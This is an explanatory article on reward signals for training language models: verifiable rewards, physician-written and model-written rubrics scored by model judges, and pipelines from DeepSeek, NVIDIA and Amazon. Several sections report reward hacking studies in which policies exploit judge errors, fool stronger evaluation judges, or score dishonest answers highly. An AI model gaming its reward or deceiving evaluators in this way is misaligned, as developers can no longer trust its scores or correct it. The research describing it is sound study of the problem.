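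Scores were low partly because models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. The order of the proposals could also shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

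A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and could not search the web. Both might have done better with more time. The low agreement may reflect hurried judgement as much as a real lack of standards, and the same is true of many preference datasets.

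### Whether progress is faster where checks exist

Wei supports verifier's law by observing that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most benchmarks are easy to verify. But he notes that a benchmark without an easy check would struggle to become popular. His observation therefore can't show that progress is slower on tasks that are hard to verify, because few people have measured progress on them. Evidence from 2026 includes some tests of those tasks.

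The research group Epoch AI has tested models on both kinds of task. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report rapid progress at Slay the Spire, a strategy video game. By October 2026 the best models won more than nine in ten runs at its basic difficulty, while six months earlier the best models had struggled to win. The game has a clear winner and can be restarted at any time. Epoch also gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and concluded that the models could not yet automate that work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested newer models in November, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

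These results fit the law, but the comparison is uneven. Winning a game at its basic difficulty may be easier than doing a professional's job. The tests of office work also measure how well models perform, while the law is about how fast they improve.

A mathematical proof can be judged on correctness, which is the easiest part to reward with an automatic check, and also on writing and citation. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research problems, had 30 experts grade proofs on all three. The best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of ten problems, two more than in the previous round. Yet a third of its answers received negative average scores, and the reviewers found the writing generally weak. Only four of the ten solutions from GPT-6 Astra, the model on which ProofCouncil runs, cited earlier work adequately. Correctness was ahead of writing and citation, but citation had also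 improved substantially since earlier rounds, even though it is harder to check automatically.

Users have noticed a similar imbalance. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what a user wanted. His account is based on his own assessment and his reading of other users' reactions, and it can't separate the effect of the training signal from that of OpenAI's other choices.

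The evidence on research skill is more mixed. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models choose experiments. On eight open-ended problems in AI research, each model decided which experiments to run, and a separate coding agent ran them. The best human expert on each task needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

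Choosing experiments seems to require judgement, but every TasteVal problem has a score, and each experiment returns a result within hours. The rapid progress in the study is therefore less a counterexample to the law than evidence that good judgement can improve quickly when its consequences are measurable. The pace also depends on the measure. Sherburn found that the models' final performance, as opposed to their efficiency, doubled every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration.

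Models have made less progress in choosing what to study. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026), Hall and Myers compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), Zhong, Xu and colleagues gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of each field, but their concrete approaches were far behind. The benchmark uses published work as the standard, so an excellent idea that nobody pursued would score badly.

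Yin's experiment is the clearest evidence against a strong version of the law. The 4-billion-parameter model improved most in conversation, where its AlpacaEval score rose from 4.3 to 61.2 with 5,000 prompts and no verifier. Conversation has no answer key, but people can compare two replies quickly, and a reward model can then predict their judgements with very little compute. Fast training therefore needs a signal that is easy to produce and close enough to what people want, and a verifier is only one way to get it. For research proposals, experts agree so little that preference labels do not yet provide such a signal either.

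## Written criteria scored by a model

Doctors can't mark the millions of answers a policy produces in training, but they can list what a good answer should contain. This list is called a rubric, and the language model that checks each answer against it is called a model judge. As with a verifier, people set the standard before the policy responds, but applying a rubric often takes judgement.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

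HealthBench is a test made up of 5,000 health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped to develop it, and physicians wrote the rubrics. Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for something a response should do and negative for a fault. The judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the score is

score = sum of the weights of all criteria met / sum of the positive weights

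Suppose a user reports chest pain, and the rubric has three criteria:

- tells the user to call an ambulance: +5
- asks how long the pain has lasted: +3
- recommends an unproven remedy: −4

A response that recommends both the ambulance and the remedy but doesn't ask about the pain meets the first and third criteria, so it scores (5 − 4) / (5 + 3) = 0.125. Without the remedy it would score 0.625, and if it also asked about the pain it would score 1. A response that only recommended the remedy would score −0.5.

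*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that also gives credit for avoiding faults, so scores run from 0 to 1. The example response would get 5/12, or 0.42, and an empty response would get 0.33 instead of 0. The choice of formula makes no difference to GRPO if GRPO divides by the standard deviation, because the gaps between the scores of answers to the same prompt keep the same proportions.

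*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to combine the criteria. The judge can check each criterion separately, with a formula combining the results, or it can read the whole list and give a single score. In the second method, the judge also has to weigh faults against strengths. Ordinary RLVR is the special case of a rubric with one criterion, that the answer is correct.

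### From broad principles to checklists

Mahmoud and colleagues trace rubric rewards to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. People wrote a list of principles for harmless behaviour. A model criticised and revised its own responses using these principles, and the developers fine-tuned it on the revisions. A model then chose which of two responses better fitted a principle, and its choices helped train a reward model. The same principles applied to every prompt, so the judging model had to interpret them for each one.

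OpenAI's rule-based rewards (2024) used narrower questions. According to *RLBFF* by Wang and colleagues, a language model checks whether a response follows specific rules, such as including a brief apology when it refuses a request. The method used only about ten rules.

*Rubrics as Rewards* instead gives each prompt its own rubric. Language models can write these rubrics, which makes it practical to cover thousands of prompts, but they write better ones when given a reference answer. Gupta and Joshi report that a policy trained on rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0 on HealthBench, compared with 35.9 for one trained on rubrics written with them.

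Binary flexible feedback (RLBFF) starts from comments that people have written about responses. Wang and colleagues used a dataset of 40,821 samples with comments from more than 7,000 annotators. A language model turned the comments into yes-or-no judgements, such as "code readability: no", and had to cite the words that supported each one. The researchers kept a judgement only if the response's other annotators had raised a similar point. This cut the judgements from 1.2 million to about 100,000, removing odd complaints but probably also some real disagreements. They then trained reward models to predict whether a response has a named quality. Developers therefore know what each score is meant to measure, unlike with an ordinary reward model.

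Developers also train models on longer documents about how to behave. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, described in December 2024, a judge scores responses against the text of the relevant safety rules. The model in training isn't given the rules at that stage, so it has to learn them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on explaining values than on fixed rules. A judge applying such a document has much more to interpret than one checking whether a response contains an apology.

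Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish three kinds of rubric, which call for one overall verdict, a score on each of several dimensions, or many yes-or-no decisions. The verdict is generally closer to correctness when the questions are smaller and more factual.

| Method | What people supply | What the judge decides | Verdict is nearer to |
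|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Principles, and separate labels for helpfulness | Which response fits a principle better | Preference |
| Rule-based rewards | Specific rules | Whether a response follows each rule | Correctness |
| Rubrics as Rewards | Criteria, or reference answers for a model to turn into criteria | Whether a response meets each criterion | Correctness for facts, preference for qualities such as clarity |
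| RLBFF | Comments on responses | Whether a response has a named quality | Preference, with a stated reason |
| Written behaviour documents | Rules and values | Whether a response follows the document | Correctness for clear rules, preference for broad values |

### How accurate the judge needs to be

A training run needs very many verdicts, so developers would like to use a cheap judge. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how much this reduces quality. They tried 52 models as judges and used 12 of them to train Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial tasks. They used three stronger models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) as reference judges to measure each training judge's accuracy and to score the trained policies.

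These are some of the results for the 8-billion-parameter policy on HealthBench, where it scored 0.33 before training:

| Training judge | Agreement with reference judges | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 86% | 0.42 |
| GPT oss 20B | 84% | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.20 | 78% | 0.46 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 78% | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 235B | 77% | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76% | 0.11 |
| LFM2 24B | 49% | 0.34 |

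Very low agreement with the reference judges was a warning sign, but otherwise agreement predicted a policy's performance poorly. Training with LFM2 24B barely improved the 8-billion-parameter policy and shrank the smallest policy's responses to about one token. Qwen3 8B agreed with the reference judges almost as often as Qwen3 235B did, yet policies trained with it collapsed, and Plesner and colleagues could not explain why.

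Agreement may predict so little because it counts each verdict separately, while GRPO uses the differences between the total scores of answers to the same prompt. In the chest-pain example, if a judge wrongly decided that every answer asked how long the pain had lasted, all the scores would rise by 0.375 and no advantage would change. A judge that made this mistake for only one answer in eight would be much more accurate, but would change which answers training reinforced. Gupta and Joshi cite a related result in which a checklist judge was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard test but trained better policies.

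Grading 1,000 HealthBench tasks cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B. Across all three subjects, policies trained with Gemma 4 26B as the judge scored on average 0.01 below the best result from any judge and achieved 95% of the improvement the best judge produced. An even cheaper option achieved only 46% of the best judge's improvement on the full HealthBench test.

The researchers picked out Gemma after seeing the results, so a developer couldn't have known in advance that it would do so well. They also didn't train any policy with the reference judges, because those were too expensive. The experiment therefore shows that a cheap judge can nearly match the best judge they tried, but a frontier judge might still do better.

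The choice of judge also mattered in *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 4-billion-parameter model with the same rubrics and five different judges, each of which gave a single overall score. HealthBench scores rose from 0.257 before training to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge. Training with some judges also led to very long answers. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, 97% of responses in a sample reached a 4,000-character limit, up from 4%. With GPT-4o-mini, a length penalty cut the average response from 3,869 characters to 1,815 without lowering the score.

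Liu and colleagues then combined two judges. Averaging their scores did not beat using the better judge alone. Leaving out the roughly 5% of responses on which the judges disagreed most raised the HealthBench score to 0.347. The best version, which also gave more weight to whichever judge was more confident, reached 0.364. However, GPT-4o-mini graded the HealthBench responses and was also a training judge in some runs, so part of the gain could come from learning GPT-4o-mini's grading tendencies.

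### How policies exploit a judge

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this problem by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they asked three stronger models to check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. They counted the judge's verdict as wrong only if all three rejected it.

With GPT-4o-mini, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving when training ended.

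The judges typically erred by accepting half of a two-part requirement, giving credit for a claim that the response had only implied, or accepting a mention of the right topic in place of the specific point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind were almost the same.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observed the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues had found with learned reward models. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade it every 20 steps. On HealthBench's hardest questions, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude fell more than 21 points from its peak.

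As a remedy, Yang and colleagues leave out a random 30–50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. They score all the answers to a prompt on the same shortened list, so the scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then doesn't earn a reward every time. If two criteria are much the same, though, dropping each with probability 50% removes both only 25% of the time. They therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the results further.

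Dropping half the criteria raised Claude's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical ones. This slowed the decline but did not stop it. The science policy without dropout had peaked at 67.5%, so stopping training at that point would have worked better than continuing with dropout.

It is difficult to know when to stop training, and Mahmoud and colleagues propose a test that needs no second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less probable those answers are when the rubric is removed. The gap narrows as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four of their main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the stronger judges' scores peaked.

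Even a stronger judge may give high scores to a policy that has learned to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which policies exploited ordinary judges of every size. When the training judge reasoned before scoring, the policy learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge used for evaluation. A rising score from a stronger judge is therefore good evidence of improvement only if the policy hasn't found a weakness that both judges share.

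### Scattered errors and exploitable errors

As with a verifier, training can tolerate a judge's scattered mistakes, but the policy can exploit mistakes it learns to trigger. Suppose a judge wrongly gives 10% of answers credit for asking how long the chest pain has lasted. If those answers have nothing in common, the policy can't learn how to earn the extra 0.375. But if the judge makes the mistake whenever an answer mentions the duration of pain without asking about it, the policy can learn to write every answer that way.

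Egashira and colleagues saw policies learn such a trick in their arithmetic experiments. When the verifier accepted wrong sums that were close to the right one, training made these sums so common that by about step 50 the verifier accepted nearly every wrong answer. A rubric judge makes a similar mistake when it accepts an answer that meets only half of a two-part requirement.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied which scoring weaknesses a policy learns to exploit. They added a bonus to a rubric score whenever a response showed a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, praise for itself or a particular format. They tested each feature on instruction-following and on health questions. The policy learned to exploit the bonus during the run in six of the eight cases, starting between steps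 68 and 478.

How soon the policy began to exploit a feature depended on whether the feature tended to appear in good answers. Features exploited within about 120 steps had been roughly as common in good answers as in bad ones, while those that took more than 450 steps had only about half the odds of appearing in good answers. This is plausibly because training on good answers also reinforces whatever else they contain. On HealthBench, a policy rewarded for praising itself scored 36.1, below both its score of 42.8 before training and the 47.4 scored by a policy trained without a bonus.

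The results from Plesner and colleagues are compatible with this. Their HealthBench runs lasted about 100 steps, while Yang and colleagues saw the scores diverge after about 240. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different learning rates and batch sizes. Plesner and colleagues did not test for reward hacking, but they saw one possible sign of it. On legal and financial tasks, average responses grew from around 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token limit, whichever judge they used. A cheap judge isn't necessarily exploitable, but one that works well in a short run may still fail in a longer one.

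### Whether a rubric makes a task verifiable

Advocates often present rubrics as a way to extend verifiable rewards to open-ended tasks. A rubric fixes the standard in advance, as verification requires, but whether each verdict follows from that standard depends on the criterion. It is nearly a matter of fact whether a response tells the user to call an ambulance, but not whether it is reassuring. Plesner's three reference judges all agreed on 81.5% of 454 HealthBench criteria. On the rest, even the strongest models interpreted the response or the criterion differently.

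The criteria can also be wrong, especially if a model wrote them. For *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. One asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the evidence included no trials on preventing infection. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0%, treating a lack of evidence as evidence of no effect. That answer scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that the evidence supported no figure scored 36.

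The researchers asked a strong model to write answers that would exploit each rubric. A dishonest answer scored at least as well as an honest one on 8–26% of 150 questions, depending on which model had written the rubrics. These rates are uncertain, because for one set of 45 rubrics, changing only the model that checked for dishonesty raised the rate from 33.3% to 75.6%. The questions were also designed to have no supportable answer, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary prompts. Rubrics based on a careful statement of what the evidence allowed were not exploited in any of 45 cases, which suggests that the main problem was the standard the rubrics applied, not the use of rubrics.

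A list of criteria can be accurate and still leave out much of what matters. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their medical policy, trained with the stronger judge, with the original model. The three frontier judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

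The rubrics encouraged this trade. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding faults or getting facts right. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or bore the reader. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics put less of their weight, 76%, on inclusion. More criteria for faults might help, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this, and their evidence that the imbalance caused the decline is only correlational. The judges' overall preferences don't prove quality either, but model judges usually favour longer answers, so their preference for the shorter originals is stronger evidence than it would otherwise be.

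A weighted sum of criteria can miss qualities that depend on how the parts of a response fit together. In the chest-pain example, a response earns 5 points for recommending an ambulance whether it does so in the first sentence or after ten paragraphs about diet. A developer could add a criterion about placement, but other combinations would remain. A rubric with 15 criteria has 105 pairs that could conflict or depend on each other, and a weighted sum accounts for none of these interactions. This matters more for a short story, which could have every feature on a list and still be dull, than for a factual medical question.

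Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, try to capture what the rubric misses by combining three scores. A judge model checks the response against the rubric, the same model rates the response as a whole from 0 to 10, and a program checks exact requirements such as a word limit. Combining the scores raised one judge's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on a benchmark of how well reward models rank responses. Training a 4-billion-parameter model with the combined score as its reward raised the model's creative-writing score from 59.4 to 79.8. The word limit is verifiable and many rubric items nearly are, but the overall rating is a preference reward in which the preference comes from a model instead of a person.

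## How current training pipelines combine the signals

Developers of general assistants usually want both signals and combine them in four main ways. They can train on one signal and then the other, send each prompt to the scorer that suits it, add several rewards together for the same response, or train separate specialist models and merge them into one. Many pipelines use more than one of these methods.

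### One signal after the other

DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, is the best-known early example of training in sequence. DeepSeek fine-tuned its base model on a few thousand worked examples, ran reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, fine-tuned again on reasoning and general data, and then ran a second round of reinforcement learning for 1,700 steps. Only the last 400 of those steps included general requests and preference-based rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that more steps with those rewards could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming problems.

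The preferences came mostly from another model, DeepSeek-V3, which judged each pair of responses four times with the order shuffled. DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and matched the lengths of winners and losers across the dataset so that the helpfulness reward model would not learn to favour long answers. DeepSeek trained a second reward model, for safety, on 106,000 responses labelled safe or unsafe. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, while the safety model scored the reasoning as well.

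NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super (April 2026) followed a similar order, with verifiable rewards first, then a separate stage for software engineering, and RLHF last. A judge trained on preferences also supplied some of the rewards in the first stage, so the two signals were not completely separate.

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains this order by how easily a policy can exploit each reward. Amazon's eight-stage pipeline places the most exploitable rewards near the end, so that training spends less time on them. The form of a reward matters less than how easily it can be exploited. The instruction-following stage uses a rubric and a model judge but comes early, because the model could already follow most instructions and had little to gain by exploiting the judge.

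For each reinforcement learning stage, the table shows scores on one test before the stage, after it, and for the finished model.

| Stage | Source of reward | Test | Before | After | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Verifier | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 68.2 | 73.5 | 75.6 |
| Coding | Tests | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 68.6 | 75.9 | 76.4 |
| Instruction following | Rubric and judge | Exact constraints (IFBench) | 63.8 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
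| General agent | Rule-based checks | Customer service (Tau2-Retail) | 74.0 | 83.8 | 85.3 |
| Coding agent | Tests | Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 65.6 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| Search agent | Model judge | Web research (Seal-0) | 48.6 | 54.0 | 51.4 |
| RLHF | Reward model | Creative writing (Arena-Hard v2) | 38.6 | 53.0 | 53.0 |

Most of the gains survived, but the coding agent's gain disappeared and the search agent lost about half of its gain. Both losses are small enough that they could be due to chance. Chang and colleagues nevertheless warn that training in this order does not protect earlier gains, because every later stage changes the same parameters.

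Their last stage also shows that RLHF is sensitive to the choice of prompts. Training on an unfiltered public prompt set made the model noticeably worse at coding and following instructions. A more varied set was too difficult for the reward model to score reliably, and scientific reasoning declined. The team settled on 75,815 filtered prompts and an existing open reward model, so the stage needed no new human labels. Even after this stage, the model scored lower on creative writing than GLM-4.5-Air (60.3), which another developer had post-trained from the same base model.

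### A different scorer for each prompt

Joint training avoids having to choose which kind of task to train on first. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3.5 Super, released in October 2026, on both kinds in a single stage of reinforcement learning. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the system sends each response to the verifier or reward model assigned to its prompt. For example, a program compiles and runs each solution to a competitive programming problem, then gives it 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less, while a reward model scores chat responses.

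This arrangement makes it easier to use rewards with different scales. GRPO compares each response only with other responses to the same prompt, all judged by the same scorer, so a style score of 9 on a chat request is never compared directly with a 1 for correct arithmetic. If the algorithm also divides by the standard deviation, the two kinds of prompt produce updates of similar strength whatever the original scales. The balance between the signals then depends mainly on how many prompts of each kind are in a batch and how often the responses to a prompt receive different scores.

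However, a batch holds a limited number of prompts. If it has 512 spread evenly over 40 kinds of task, each kind gets about 13. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a larger model, gives this as a reason for training specialist models. As the team added more kinds of task, each one contributed less to an update, and balancing them became harder.

Sometimes one response needs to satisfy two standards, and sending different prompts to different scorers does not help. A maths tutor's answer, for example, should be both correct and clear, so a developer may want to reward both qualities.

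### Several rewards for one response

Suppose a verifier gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a reward model scores style from 0 to 10. If the two scores are added, a right answer with a style score of 4 gets 5, and a wrong answer with a style score of 9 gets 9. In a group with four of each, the mean is 7 and the standard deviation is 2, so each right answer has an advantage of −1, each wrong one has an advantage of +1, and training makes the wrong answers more likely.

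The simplest correction is to divide the style score by 10. The right answer then totals 1.4 and the wrong one 0.9, so the advantages change sign. With this change, a right answer always scores higher than a wrong one, unless the right answer has a style score of 0 and the wrong one has a 10, in which case both total 1. A slightly larger divisor would break that tie.

A policy may still earn more reward by becoming less accurate. Suppose careful work gives a 50% chance of a right answer and a style score of 4, while focusing on presentation gives a 20% chance and a style score of 9. The average reward is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 for careful work and 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 for presentation. The rescaled reward ranks a right answer above a wrong one, but it also gives credit for style when the answer is wrong, and the policy can get that credit much more reliably than credit for being right.

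Rescaling also fails when every answer in a group is wrong. If half of them have a style score of 4 and half have 9, their rewards are 0.4 and 0.9, and subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns these into advantages of −1 and +1. The update is as strong as if half the answers had been right, but it trains the model only on differences in style between wrong answers.

Paying for style only when the answer is right removes both problems:

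reward = correctness × (1 + style / 10)

The right answer still earns 1.4, but the wrong one now earns 0. Careful work earns 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7 on average, compared with 0.2 × 1.9 = 0.38 for focusing on presentation. If every answer in a group is wrong, they all earn 0 and provide no training signal, while a group of all right answers trains the model on style.

The size of the bonus still matters. If concentrating on presentation lowered accuracy only from 50% to 40%, it would earn 0.4 × 1.9 = 0.76, more than careful work would earn. With a small bonus, a policy can give up only a little accuracy and still gain reward. NVIDIA used a small difference in reward to encourage shorter reasoning in one of the specialists for Nemotron 3.5 Super, which answers questions about videos and tracks objects in them. Correct responses keep their full reward if the reasoning is at most 1,024 tokens long. The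 reward then falls gradually to 95% at 4,096 tokens and stays there. A policy that is right half the time would therefore gain on average from shorter reasoning only if its accuracy stayed above 47.5%.

Even a small bonus can have a large effect in GRPO. If all the answers in a group are right, only the bonus separates them, and dividing by the standard deviation makes the resulting advantages as large as those from a difference in correctness. Chang and colleagues dropped the division in their search-agent stage for a related reason. With 16 responses, a single success gets an advantage of 3.75 whether it beats the others by a full point or by 0.1 points of partial credit, so a grading error can affect training as much as a real solution. In a direct comparison, the version without division scored higher on held-out questions at every check, ending at 64.8% versus 58.7%.

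### A documented case of added rewards

*FLOORA* (Rezaei-Shoshtari, Wozniczka and colleagues, 2026) adds a preference score to verifiable rewards for every response. Its models draw floor plans for apartment buildings, and the largest has under 2 billion parameters, so they are far from general assistants. The task needs both signals because a program can check whether rooms overlap, but architects are better at judging whether a layout is good.

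Architects ranked and edited the models' plans, which produced 90,000 pairwise preferences for training a reward model. The verifiable part of the reward checks that all the spaces lie inside the building, that none overlap and that together they fill the floor. These three geometric scores are combined by taking the cube root of their product, so a plan that passes two checks but completely fails the third scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.67. Other checks cover features such as the number of corridors and the size of apartments.

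The reward model's output has no upper or lower limit, so the researchers compress it before adding it:

total reward = λ × tanh(preference score / α) + weighted verifiable rewards

The parameter λ sets the weight of the preference part, and the function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. Without this step, the preference score dominated the verifiable rewards. Values of α from 1 to 4 worked well, but the verifiable scores fell at 10.

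A plausible explanation is that a small α makes the preference reward level off sooner. Raising the preference score from 6 to 9 adds 0.03 to the reward when α is 3, but 0.18 when α is 10. With the smaller value, a plan that architects would already like can gain little more from preference, so any further increase in reward comes mostly from the verifiable checks. This does not guarantee that correctness comes first, because the preference part can still differ by almost 2λ between two plans, which may be more than the difference in their verifiable scores.

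Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues also trained models on the verifiable rewards alone, and used a vision-language model to compare their plans with those from models trained on preferences as well. In these comparisons, adding preferences made the 410-million-parameter model worse but helped larger ones, most of all at 1.7 billion parameters. They suggest that a small reward model cannot learn the architects' preferences well enough, and that a small policy cannot act on them.

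### Merging specialists

The fourth method trains several models separately and then merges their abilities into one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage of its previous pipeline with this approach. DeepSeek first fine-tunes a specialist model for each area, such as mathematics, coding or following instructions, and then trains it with GRPO on rewards suited to that area. More than ten specialists then act as teachers for the final model.

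The merging technique is on-policy distillation, which trains the student on its own responses to match a teacher's probabilities. It works as follows:

1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. A teacher for that kind of prompt reads the response and computes the probability it would have given each token.
3. An update makes tokens more likely where the teacher's probability is higher than the student's, and less likely where it is lower.

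The student writes the whole response and the teacher gives guidance on it, with no score from a verifier or reward model. The guidance therefore covers the situations that the student's own choices lead to, including its mistakes. Fine-tuning on a teacher's finished answers would show the student only the situations that the teacher reaches.

DeepSeek writes the loss as a weighted sum over teachers:

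loss = Σ wᵢ × KL(student ‖ teacherᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of each teacher. The KL divergence is the same measure that penalises a policy for moving away from its starting model, but now it pulls the student towards a teacher. At each token, NVIDIA's version estimates it from the token that the student chose and uses this advantage:

advantage = log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

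Suppose the student gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5, while the teacher gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The first token has an advantage of log(0.8/0.5), or +0.47, and the second has log(0.2/0.5), or −0.92. The average advantage is about −0.22, and the KL divergence is its negative, 0.22. When the student's probabilities match the teacher's, both advantages are zero.

This method scores every token, rather than giving one score for the whole response as an ordinary verifier does. DeepSeek compares the probabilities of every possible next token, because estimates based only on the chosen token varied a lot and often made training unstable. The full comparison takes a lot of computing resources, since the vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens.

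The distillation signal is closely connected to the rewards that produced the teacher. If the teacher starts as a copy of the student and training finds the best policy under a KL penalty, then by the formula behind DPO, log(teacher's probability / student's probability) for a whole response equals reward / β, minus a constant for each prompt. At the start of distillation, the student in effect receives the teacher's reward, spread over the tokens. Real teachers don't reach that optimum exactly, but this helps explain why distillation can pass on what a specialist learned without running its verifier again. Distillation can pass on bad habits in the same way. A chat teacher that has learned to flatter will make flattering tokens more likely in the student too.

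### The shares in Nemotron 3.5 Super

Nemotron 3.5 Super combines joint training with merging. After 120 steps of joint reinforcement learning, NVIDIA used the resulting model both as the student and as the starting point for its main specialist teachers. The agentic teacher trained on tasks such as fixing software and searching for information. The reasoning teacher trained mostly on science questions, and a language model compared its answers with reference answers. The vision teachers also trained on verifiable rewards.

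The alignment teacher trained mainly with RLHF. A reward model compared each response with a fixed response from Google's Gemma 4 31B and scored it on several criteria, and the average of those scores was the reward. NVIDIA had collected new preference data for this stage, which also trained the teacher to decline to answer when it was too uncertain.

Distillation had two stages, with these shares of prompts:

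| Teacher | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 35% | – |
| Reasoning | 25% | – |
| Alignment | 20% | 30% |
| Vision tool use | 15% | 20% |
| Vision reasoning | – | 20% |
| Video reasoning and tracking | – | 20% |
| Self-anchor | 5% | 10% |

The self-anchor is a frozen copy of the student taken at the start of each stage. At first it gives the same probabilities as the student, so it provides no signal. As the student changes, the anchor pulls it back toward those initial probabilities on tasks that no specialist covers, much as a KL penalty would. In the second stage, the anchor also covers the agentic and reasoning tasks.

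NVIDIA used two stages because some test scores peaked after a few steps and then declined, while others improved slowly. The first stage gave more weight to the group that peaked early, and the second concentrated on chat and vision. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* gives the shares by prompt, so they don't measure how strongly each teacher affects the student. An agentic task of tens of thousands of tokens provides many more token-level comparisons than a short chat reply.

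The second stage also limits how strongly a teacher can discourage a token. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it one in a million, the ordinary advantage is about −13. NVIDIA instead compares the student with a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student. The mixture's probability is always at least 80% of the student's, so the advantage can't fall below log(0.8), or about −0.22. This keeps a few extreme differences between the two models from destabilising the student.

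Specialist training and distillation can be repeated. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA merged a first set of teachers, trained new ones from the merged model and distilled again. Some of these teachers also learned from both kinds of signal. The teacher for following instructions and stating facts trained on verifiable tasks, with RLHF data included to keep its responses helpful and prevent it from overfitting to those tasks.

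### When the policy is also the judge

Training DeepSeek-V4's specialists still requires rewards for tasks without an answer key. For these, DeepSeek replaced ordinary (scalar) reward models with a generative reward model, a language model that reasons about a response before scoring it against a rubric. The policy itself serves as the reward model, and DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to improve its judging and its answers together.

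DeepSeek's approach may keep the judge from falling behind the policy. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that larger policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model during RLHF, especially when the reward model was smaller or less capable. NVIDIA responded by building a separate judge from a version of Ultra. DeepSeek keeps the judge as large as the policy without training a second model.

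Using the same model as both policy and judge could make errors harder to detect. If the model wrongly believes that a drug is safe, it may recommend the drug and then approve the recommendation. More reasoning would not necessarily help, because the same false belief could affect both the answer and the judgment. The model's judging may also change during training, so its scores can rise because its answers have improved or because its judging has become more lenient. Telling these apart would require an outside reference, such as human labels or a different model.

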